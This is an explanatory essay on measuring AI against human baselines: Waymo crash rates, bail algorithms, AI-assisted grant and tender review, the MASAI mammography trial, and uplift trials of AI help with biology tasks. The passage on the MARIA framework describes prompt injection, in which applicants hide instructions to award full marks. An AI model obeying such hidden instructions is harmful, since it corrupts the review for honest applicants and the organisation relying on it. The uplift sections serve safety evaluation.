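The test may have undercounted Waymo's crashes. Police were involved in 16% of the crashes that the researchers judged not reportable, according to figures Jang quotes from the study. If that share holds for driverless Waymos and all of those crashes belong in the count, the total rises from 64 to about 110. The reduction would then be roughly 45%, much smaller but still substantial.

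The results also varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo had begun limited service there only in 2024, so the figure is based on very few crashes and is weak evidence of a problem. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark.

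San Francisco is harder to explain, because Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. Part of the gap must come from counting different outcomes over different years. The benchmarks also cover different areas. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, and did not weight their benchmark by where Waymo drives. If the robotaxis spent most of their time in the crowded centre, where people crash more, that method would understate their advantage.

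IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, and Waymo's hub shows 82% fewer. This agreement supports the benchmark, since the IIHS researchers built theirs separately. It gives less support to the Waymo data, because both studies rely on the company's own mileage figures and crash reports.

The wording of those reports can mislead. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognised only seven of these from the text. Human readers may do better, but they read the same descriptions.

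Even so, Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, contrary to the common worry that robotaxis get hit from behind more often because they brake abruptly. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

### Companies that publish no mileage

Some of the same 736 crashes involved cars from Zoox or from Cruise, which General Motors owned. IIHS judged 50 of Cruise's crashes reportable, 10 of Zoox's, and 10 from other companies. It could not calculate crash rates for these companies because they publish little or no mileage data.

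Cruise's crashes passed the test 35% of the time, compared with 18% to 19% for the others. Its crashes may have been worse, or it may have reported fewer trivial ones, but it is impossible to tell which without mileage data.

Jang's analysis works around the missing mileage by comparing only the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. It covers every company that files reports and compares 828 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%.

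In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the two counts are equal, because each such crash has one striking driver and one struck driver. Without Waymo, the largest operator, the ratio was about one to seven, though the uncertainty interval is wide. This is some evidence that other companies' cars also rarely run into the vehicle ahead. The ratio doesn't measure how often they crash, because a fleet could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo but ten times as many per mile.

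The reports are hard to sort by company because companies record the driver of a driverless car differently. Waymo enters "None", while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "None" to find all the driverless crashes in those years gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

Towing can also be a misleading sign of a severe crash, because companies often tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. In Jang's full set of reports, the automated car was the only one towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang treated any tow as a sign of a severe crash, reversing accidents seemed to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes as they do for human drivers. But no reversing accidents counted as severe when Jang considered only tows of the other vehicle.

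### Empty cars and extra miles

In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. Jang found that 52% of the driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this accounts for about 42% of the difference. A robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside who might get hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. When robotaxis were carrying passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of their crashes.

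Having fewer people hurt because some cars are empty is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence that the software drives well. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good argument, because if empty cars explained most of the fall in injuries, airbag deployments should have fallen much less.

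Empty trips still add driving that a private car would not have done, and a crash rate per mile does not account for it. Waymo argues that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only if it raised the total amount of driving by more than 80%. The threshold is higher than that, because at 18% of the human crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before crashes increased. This calculation applies only to trips that somebody would otherwise have driven.

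### One child, two imagined drivers

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, that collision would have had more than five times the energy.

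This applies the marginal-risk method to a single crash, with an imagined driver as the baseline. Waymo's research describes this driver as "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", which is a stricter standard than the average driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, confirmed the approach speed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), its preliminary account from March, drew on video from the school and the Waymo car. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road between her car and a large SUV in front of it. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The investigators had not yet determined the cause and gave no speed at impact, so the 6 mph and 14 mph figures both come from Waymo alone.

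They also reported that the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in under two seconds.

NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV, which differs from the NTSB's later account. The agency noted that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and set out to examine whether the car had been appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time.

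Waymo's comparison does not address that question. If the imagined driver is in the "same situation", they are also going 17 mph when the girl appears, so the model compares only how quickly each driver then reacts and how hard each one brakes.

By a rough calculation, a Waymo approaching at 15 mph instead of 17 would have stopped before it reached her. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by a fixed amount over a given distance. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph.

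The same calculation applies to the human driver. Braking from 17 mph to 14 reduces the square of the speed by 93, so an equally attentive person who had seen the children and slowed to 10 mph beforehand would have hit the girl at less than 3 mph, if at all. Both calculations slightly understate the benefit of going slower, because a slower car also covers less ground before the brakes take hold.

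If its inputs are right, Waymo's model can therefore support the claim that the car reacted faster than an alert person would have from the same speed and position. Waymo's statement does not include the distances and reaction times needed to check this. The model can't establish that a careful person would have been driving at that speed, and one crash can't show which driver hits fewer children. The fleet's record is better evidence for that comparison. The fleet had seven pedestrian injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 93.

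## How can AI be compared with workers whose errors were never measured?

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because police record crashes and governments estimate mileage. Most workplaces keep no such record of their mistakes. An office that has judged grant applications for 20 years can usually count how many it approved, but it can't say how many of those decisions were wrong. The baseline risk is therefore unknown when an AI system takes over some of the work.

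Chen and colleagues, who developed the MARIA framework at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, list two reasons why the right answers may be missing, besides outcomes that are unknowable or delayed. The answers may be too expensive to establish. Three experts could each spend five hours on a research paper and reach a very reliable verdict, but no conference could afford that for every submission. An organisation may also choose not to track how accurate or fair its reviewers are, or keep the results to itself.

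If workers' errors were never measured because outcomes are slow to appear or expensive to check, an organisation can wait longer or spend more. If it chose not to check its reviewers, it has a poor excuse for skipping the check when it wants to replace them. Errors are hardest to measure when the outcomes can't be known, and research on bail shows how far a clever study design can get around that problem.

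### What a detained defendant would have done

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's mistake is visible, but nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who detained everyone would therefore seem to make no mistakes. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

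*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with judges by using differences in how lenient the judges are. When courts assign cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, 18 of whom commit a crime before trial. A strict judge releases 80 out of 100, and 15 of them do. An algorithm then picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. Researchers know what all 90 did, so they can check its choices without guessing how a detained person would have behaved. If six of the ten committed crimes, the remaining 80 include 12 offenders, fewer than the strict judge's 15 at the same release rate.

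This method works only for algorithms that detain more people than the lenient judge did. It can't test whether some of the people that judge detained could have been released safely. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Both policies would free some people whom judges had detained, so these figures depend on an estimate of what those people would have done if released.

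An experiment can avoid some of this guesswork. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment in 948 randomly chosen cases and none in 943 others. The assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return to court.

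The judge can make two kinds of error: releasing on a signature somebody who then offends, and demanding cash bail from somebody who would not have offended. Only the first kind is visible. Let F be the share of defendants who are visible errors, B the share who get cash bail, and p the share who would offend if released on a signature. The cash-bail group then includes p − F people who would have offended, so the hidden errors are B − (p − F), and

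total error rate = F + B − (p − F) = 2F + B − p

Nobody knows p, but random assignment makes it the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. They can therefore use the trial to find how much the assessment changed the judge's error rate without knowing either group's rate.

It found no significant change. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation slightly more often when the judge had seen it, in 75.5% of cases compared with 69.9%, but the judge demanded cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases either way.

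The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the assessment had replaced the judge. No group in the trial had its bail set that way, so they could calculate only upper and lower limits on the difference in errors. These limits showed that the assessment alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crimes. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, often for people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model also did worse than the judge, but the paper dates from October 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models.

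These results don't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' findings. Their algorithm used machine learning to rank defendants, and they compared it with judges at the same jailing rate, while the Wisconsin assessment was a simple points formula that was harsher than the judge. An algorithm may also predict better than judges without improving their decisions, because judges can ignore it. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre (2026) treats how well an algorithm predicts and whether it improves decisions as separate questions, and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

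### Comparing two processes without the right answers

MARIA is meant for organisations that can't run such studies. It uses three kinds of relative measure in place of the right answers. A computer can calculate all three from the outputs of the old and new processes, but each can mislead in a different way.

| Kind of measure | What evaluators test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Whether a system gives similar results when they run it again or reword the input | A system can make the same mistake every time |
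| Capability | Benchmark scores, agreement with human reviewers, speed and cost | Agreement rewards an AI for copying human errors |
| Interaction dominance | Who wins simple games, such as trying to change an opponent's mind | A persuasive reviewer can be wrong |

Chen and colleagues tried the first two kinds on the case described earlier, in which an AI replaces one of two human document reviewers and another person steps in if the two scores differ too much. They had each application re-evaluated ten times and tested reworded and reordered versions.

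The results are reported without figures. Both human and AI reviewers scored consistently across repeated runs, but at systematically different levels, and the AI was slightly more sensitive to changes in wording. The AI agreed with human reviewers less often than those reviewers generally agreed with each other. The scores also shifted in a way that might favour large suppliers. The AI made reviewing faster but created new security problems, such as prompt injection, in which an applicant hides instructions to the AI in a document.

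The organisation can use these findings to decide where to investigate, but they don't show which process makes better decisions. Lower agreement between the AI and the humans could mean that the AI was wrong more often, or that it was right where they were wrong.

The comparison also assumes that the human process is tolerable. If two human reviewers wrongly reject a fifth of good applications, an AI that rejects the same fifth adds no risk, even though both processes may be unacceptable. The comparison then gives nobody a reason to fix the problem.

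Chen and colleagues also assume that nobody has trained the AI on the organisation's past decisions in a way that would reproduce their flaws. The assumption is sensible, and an organisation can check it if it controls the training data.

The remaining assumption is that the AI brings no new kinds of risk that would overwhelm existing safeguards. Prompt injection puts this in doubt. A human reviewer would not obey a hidden instruction to award full marks, but an AI might, and applicants could share the trick once somebody found it. Tests on old applications would miss this because those applicants were not trying to fool an AI.

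### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two reviewers each make a yes-or-no decision on every application. A third person sees only the applications they disagree on, so an error that both reviewers make goes unnoticed.

| Errors by the two reviewers | Cases where they disagree | Errors that go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets 10% wrong, independently | 18% | 1% |
| Each gets 10% wrong, on the same cases | 0% | 10% |
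| One gets 10% wrong and the other gets none wrong | 10% | 0% |

If two people each make independent errors in 10% of cases, and one is replaced by an AI that makes the same errors as the other, disagreements fall from 18% to zero. The process looks perfectly consistent, but ten times as many errors go unnoticed. The disagreement rate can also make a good AI look bad. If two people with the same training make the same mistakes, replacing one with a flawless AI raises disagreements from zero to 10% but eliminates the unnoticed errors.

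*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes a tender-evaluation system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o with the scoring rules in the prompt. The system was not trained on past decisions, because learning to copy them would have inflated its agreement with human evaluators. But a model can make the same mistakes as people without having seen their decisions, for example if both prefer well-written applications.

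The follow-up also set a 5% limit for inconsistent decisions and reported with 95% confidence that the AI–human pair, at 2.8%, was below it. The human pair's rate was 3.0%, so the AI–human pair's rate could have been 50% higher than that and still passed. The confidence claim looks too strong for 200 cases. If each case counts once, 2.8% is about six cases, and the 95% interval extends to about 6%, above the limit.

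Expert checks would give firmer evidence, but it matters which cases the experts see. Chen and colleagues suggest that when human and AI reviewers disagree, organisations should save these checks for critical or high-risk cases. This resolves disputes efficiently but can't find errors that both reviewers make. To find those, experts also need to check a random sample of cases on which the reviewers agreed. If they found no errors in 300 such cases, the rule of three would put the rate of shared errors below about 1% with 95% confidence. At 15 expert hours per case, this would take 4,500 hours, too much for a small office but feasible for a government that awards billions in contracts.

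### Waiting for the missed cancers

Radiologists don't know at the time which tumours they have missed. But many are diagnosed before the next screening, and doctors call these interval cancers. Swedish researchers used them to compare AI with existing practice in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the AI also marked suspicious areas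 on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

The trial therefore compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it. It never tested AI alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists decided which women to call back for further tests.

The detection and workload figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The others come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published after two years of follow-up.

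| Outcome | Radiologists with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom radiologists cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

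With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and they gave no more false alarms.

### How a non-inferiority trial works

The main question in MASAI was whether AI would lead to more interval cancers. Because AI would save so much work, it could be worth using even if it was no better than double reading at preventing them. The researchers therefore designed a non-inferiority trial, with a margin of 20% fixed in advance.

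The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI narrowly passed, because the top of that interval had to be no higher than 1.2.

The best estimate is that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the data are consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* therefore describes the reduction as non-significant. The trial gives good evidence that AI did not make interval cancers much more common, but it doesn't show that AI made them rarer.

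The choice of margin is partly a value judgment. Lång and colleagues say they set it by considering workload together with interval cancers. A 20% increase in interval cancers would have meant about one extra case for every 2,800 women screened. Statistics can't determine whether saving almost half the readings justifies that increase. Small losses that are acceptable in single trials could also add up over a series of them.

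MASAI also had an absolute safety limit. After about 80,000 women had joined, the researchers checked the rate at which radiologists in the AI group were finding cancers. They could have stopped the trial if the rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5, but it was 6.1.

### What MASAI leaves open

The rates work out to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, so the other 65 cancers found at screening need another explanation.

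Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing tumours of a kind that doctors will find in the control group at a later screening. Others may be overdiagnosis, cancers that would never have caused harm, and chance could explain some of the difference. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra invasive cancers were mainly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancers, the non-invasive cancers least likely to become dangerous. This is evidence against overdiagnosis as the main explanation, but only longer follow-up can show how much the women gained from earlier detection.

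Given these results, hospitals may also be tempted to let AI clear low-risk mammograms alone. In Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women, 30,464 mammograms had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found only six cancers among them. If the AI had cleared all of these without a radiologist, screening would have missed those six, or about 2.5% of the 244 cancers found in the AI group. This is a useful estimate of part of the harm, but the study did not test AI working alone. Radiologists might also read less carefully after years of relying on the scores.

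MASAI tested one AI system at one reading centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. A hospital with less experienced staff might get better or worse results.

### Who counts as the human?

MASAI's baseline was radiologists doing their normal job. Evaluations of general-purpose AI models often use people recruited for the study instead, and the result depends heavily on who those people are. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 such baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between humans and AI reliably. Its reporting checklist covers who the participants were, how many took part, how much effort they made, which tools they could use and how much they were paid.

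Two studies from 2026 measured their human baselines under very different conditions. *AwarenessBench*, a test of language models' cognitive abilities, recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. Each earned $70 for up to about five hours' work and could not use search engines or chatbots. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* recruited 424 online workers with experience of evaluating AI and excluded four for failing attention checks. The workers earned £15 an hour and spent about three minutes on each question. They could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone.

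A model that beats the first group has outperformed people working without AI, but people in the second group may already be using it. The number of participants also matters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of 12 people is uncertain by almost 10 points either way, so a model that scored five points higher might be no better than that group.

The right people to compare AI with also depend on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. This suits its aim of measuring how close AI is to general human ability, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to replace a specialist. Most adults can't read a mammogram, so software could easily beat them and still be far worse than a radiologist. Limiting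 people to the AI's tools can also make the human baseline too weak if workers normally consult colleagues or records that the AI can't use.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, asks for similar details, including participants' qualifications and the resources they could use. If developers have no human baseline, it asks them to explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and to provide another point of reference, such as expert judgment.

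## How does a trial measure the help that AI gives someone seeking to do harm?

The MASAI trial could test radiologists on their normal work, but nobody can run a trial in which terrorists try to build weapons. To measure how much AI would help such people, researchers instead give volunteers a safer task that stands in for the attack. They randomly assign the volunteers to two groups, called arms. The control arm uses existing resources, usually the internet, and the other arm gets the same resources plus AI. Graders judge the work without knowing who had AI, and the difference between the arms' results is the uplift.

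The most detailed public example is a trial that Active Site, a nonprofit, ran in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Seventy-six of them had only the internet, and 77 also had AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Two couriers who took no part in the grading collected coded samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them.

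The 153 include another 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions to count as having finished the study. The main analysis kept them in their original arms and counted unfinished work as failure. If frustration with AI had driven people to quit, an analysis of only those who finished would have missed that effect.

Blinding the graders is easier than blinding the participants, who will almost certainly notice that they are talking to a chatbot. Participants who expect AI to help may try harder. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in uplift studies, notes that this effect can count either as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI.

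### Stand-ins for the attacker and the attack

Most volunteers lack an attacker's motives and persistence. Researchers can offer bonuses for reaching milestones, but bonuses also give people in the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Some organisations recruit their own employees or people with security clearances, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that these participants may know more than many attackers would.

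Trials define "novice" differently. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields. An Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), required chemistry and biology participants to have taken at least one college-level course but not to have completed a degree in the field.

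In the Amazon study, 527 participants planned attacks on paper. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether its writer had used AI. Paper planning is cheaper than laboratory work and can cover a whole attack, but nobody can test the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have worked. Many of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* considered it a highly dubious substitute for doing the work. Paper planning probably overstates uplift, because AI is good at producing text and a written plan requires no manual skill.

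Tests on a computer have a similar weakness. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but someone who correctly answers a question about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out.

Physical trials test that ability, but they also leave out some steps. Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. These omissions make success easier in both arms than it would be in reality. Their effect on uplift is harder to predict, because AI might help more or less with the missing steps than with the ones tested. Researchers also have to choose which of the many routes to the same goal to test, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

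### What the AI arm gets

Active Site used models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This was the right way to find out what the models could do if their safeguards failed, and it is also the relevant test for open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. A trial with safeguards on measures the product as sold. If that trial finds no uplift, the model may have refused to help, in which case the result holds only until somebody finds a way around the refusals.

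Participants also need to know how to use AI. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before assigning them to arms. Training only the AI arm might have taught that group some biology, which would have inflated the measured uplift. Even after the training, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an easy way to show a chatbot what has gone wrong. More training might have increased the uplift. People who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells, the only task on which the researchers checked this. But this is only weak evidence that heavier use doesn't help, because people who were struggling may have used AI more.

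The trial allowed 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours. Anthropic's threshold for this kind of risk, as quoted in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety, assumed that attackers had up to a year. Extra time could increase the uplift if people with AI learned to use it better, or reduce it if people without AI caught up.

Active Site also barred both arms from sending messages or posting questions on forums. This kept outside help from affecting the comparison, but a real attacker could ask an expert for advice under some pretext. If human advice can replace much of what AI offers, a trial without it will overstate the uplift.

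### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 6% of people succeed at a task without AI and 12% succeed with it. A trial should have a good chance of detecting a doubling. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance, or 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

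The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 6% to 12%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036 ≈ 353

The trial would therefore need about 350 people per arm, or 700 in total. The number depends heavily on the success rates:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 6% | 9% | 1,200 |
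| 6% | 12% | 350 |
| 6% | 18% | 110 |
| 30% | 60% | 40 |

Active Site's trial had about 76 people per arm. That would have been enough to detect a difference between the rates its researchers had planned for, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and only 6.6% of the control arm completed the core sequence. By the formula above, a trial of this size has about a 25% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%. Hong and colleagues estimated their power to detect a doubling of the odds at about 36%, and their main test was one-sided, which is easier to pass than a two-sided test.

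In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 skilled forecasters and subject experts about the trial. Like the researchers, the respondents underestimated the difficulty, and their forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it were too high. A larger pilot study might have revealed the difficulty before the trial began.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives can mislead a young field. At that level, a trial that needed 350 people per arm needs about 600. The stricter level may be sensible for claims that AI makes workers more productive. For dangerous capabilities, a false positive leads to unnecessary safeguards, while a missed effect could leave people free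 to use a dangerous model. The stricter level is therefore cautious only if the trial is also made large enough that it is no more likely to miss a real effect.

### Why a null result can hide a large effect

If 5 of 76 people succeed in each arm of a trial, the best estimate is that AI makes no difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.3 to 3.3, so AI could have tripled the success rate or cut it by two-thirds. Reporting only that the difference was "not significant" would hide this uncertainty.

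To show that uplift is small, researchers can run a non-inferiority test like MASAI's and set the margin at the largest uplift they would tolerate. If the true success rate is 6% in both arms, a trial needs about 250 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of six percentage points. Without such a margin, a company could get a reassuring null result by running a small trial.

A trial can learn more from the same number of participants if it also measures intermediate milestones. More people reach the halfway point than finish, and more common outcomes need smaller samples. Safety comparisons of driverless cars likewise reach a conclusion sooner when they count injuries rather than deaths. Hong and colleagues set a milestone for each task in advance and later divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. Milestones can mislead, however, because AI may help with the easy early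 steps but not with the one that stops most people.

A statistical model can also pool evidence from several tasks. Hong and colleagues used one in which evidence about each of the five tasks informed the estimates for the others, and which allowed for differences in participants' skill. For the core sequence, this narrowed the interval for the risk ratio from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35. The extra precision depends on assuming that the effects are similar across tasks. Participants' chat logs give some reason to doubt this, since the AI gave useful instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when helping with DNA. The researchers also chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so its result is less convincing than one from an analysis they had committed to in advance.

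*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), based on a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, rejects statistical power as a goal. It argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Such description is a good use of a small pilot and can reveal problems that a success rate would hide. But companies have promised extra safeguards when their models cross certain thresholds, and whether a model has crossed one is a yes-or-no question.

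### A control arm in a world full of AI

A drug trial can usually keep the drug from its control group, but keeping AI from a control group is much harder because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results and many ordinary websites contain AI-written text. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on the laptops it provided, but no filter can reliably remove every page written with AI.

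Participants can also use AI at home. In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm said they had occasionally used it to help with the study, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Others may have used it without admitting it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty at the end of a study, so that people can admit using AI without losing pay and researchers can exclude their data.

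Hidden use of AI in the control arm makes uplift look smaller. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 6% to 12%, but a fifth of the control arm secretly uses it and benefits just as much. The control arm's success rate becomes 7.2%, and the measured uplift falls from 6 percentage points to 4.8. To detect the smaller difference, the trial would need about 590 people per arm instead of 350.

Even if researchers block all AI use in the control arm, they only imitate a pre-AI baseline, so the trial estimates how much AI in general has changed what people can do. To learn what the new model adds, they need a post-AI baseline, where the control arm can use the AI already available.

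Comparing a new model with existing AI can hide a gradual rise in risk, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. If the control group each year uses the previous year's AI, the success rate with the newest model could rise from 9% to 12% to 15%, but each trial would show an uplift of only three percentage points. A trial with three arms (no AI, existing AI and the new model) would show both the yearly increase and the total increase, but it would need 50% more participants.

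### Results that arrive after the next model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, helped with the Active Site trial and published five lessons from it in February 2026. The main one is that careful trials take too long for commercial release schedules. A company typically has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial's laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues published their results almost eight months after the first session.

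New releases can also change a trial while it is running. Active Site added two new models to the AI arm in August, the second four days before the trial ended. Its results therefore reflect access to a changing set of models and cannot show how the newest would have performed over the full eight weeks. Developers can alter existing models without announcing it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers can avoid this if developers guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

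METR proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the faster tests that companies can run on every model. AI already outscores experts on most biology benchmarks, so a benchmark can no longer rule out danger by showing that a model knows less than an expert. A trial can measure how much a model's knowledge helps people in practice. The proposal assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the evidence about such a model has to come before its release.

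The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and notes that adding another model is easy once participants have been recruited. That is true if the new model is added to a shared pool, but measuring each model separately would require a new group of participants for each, which could mean hundreds of people at the success rates above.

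METR also warns that trials may underestimate what people will eventually do with a model, because users take time to learn how to use it and other developers may build tools that make it more useful. It therefore advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Safeguards can take months to develop, and a company that waited for the result would have to delay its release or release the model without them.

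### From uplift to expected harm

A trial measures a change in success at a task, which is only one part of the added risk. If N is the number of people who attempt an attack, p their chance of success and D the damage from a success, then

added harm = N₁p₁D₁ − N₀p₀D₀

where 1 marks the values with AI and 0 those without it. If AI changes only the chance of success, this becomes N × (p₁ − p₀) × D.

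Suppose 100 people each attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. If AI doubles their chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%, it adds 10 expected deaths. If it doubles their chance from 5% to 10%, it adds 5,000. If AI also tripled the number of attempts in the first case, it would add 50 expected deaths instead of 10.

A trial's success rate also differs from the p in this formula because it covers only some of the steps in an attack. If 6% of people complete the laboratory work without AI and 12% with it, but only one in a hundred of those could complete the other steps, the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.06% to 0.12%. The risk still doubles, but the increase is 0.06 percentage points rather than the six measured in the trial. The Frontier Model Forum similarly cautions that information alone may not overcome obstacles such as access to a laboratory or dangerous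 materials. AI could also help with some of those obstacles, which would make the ratio larger than the trial suggests.

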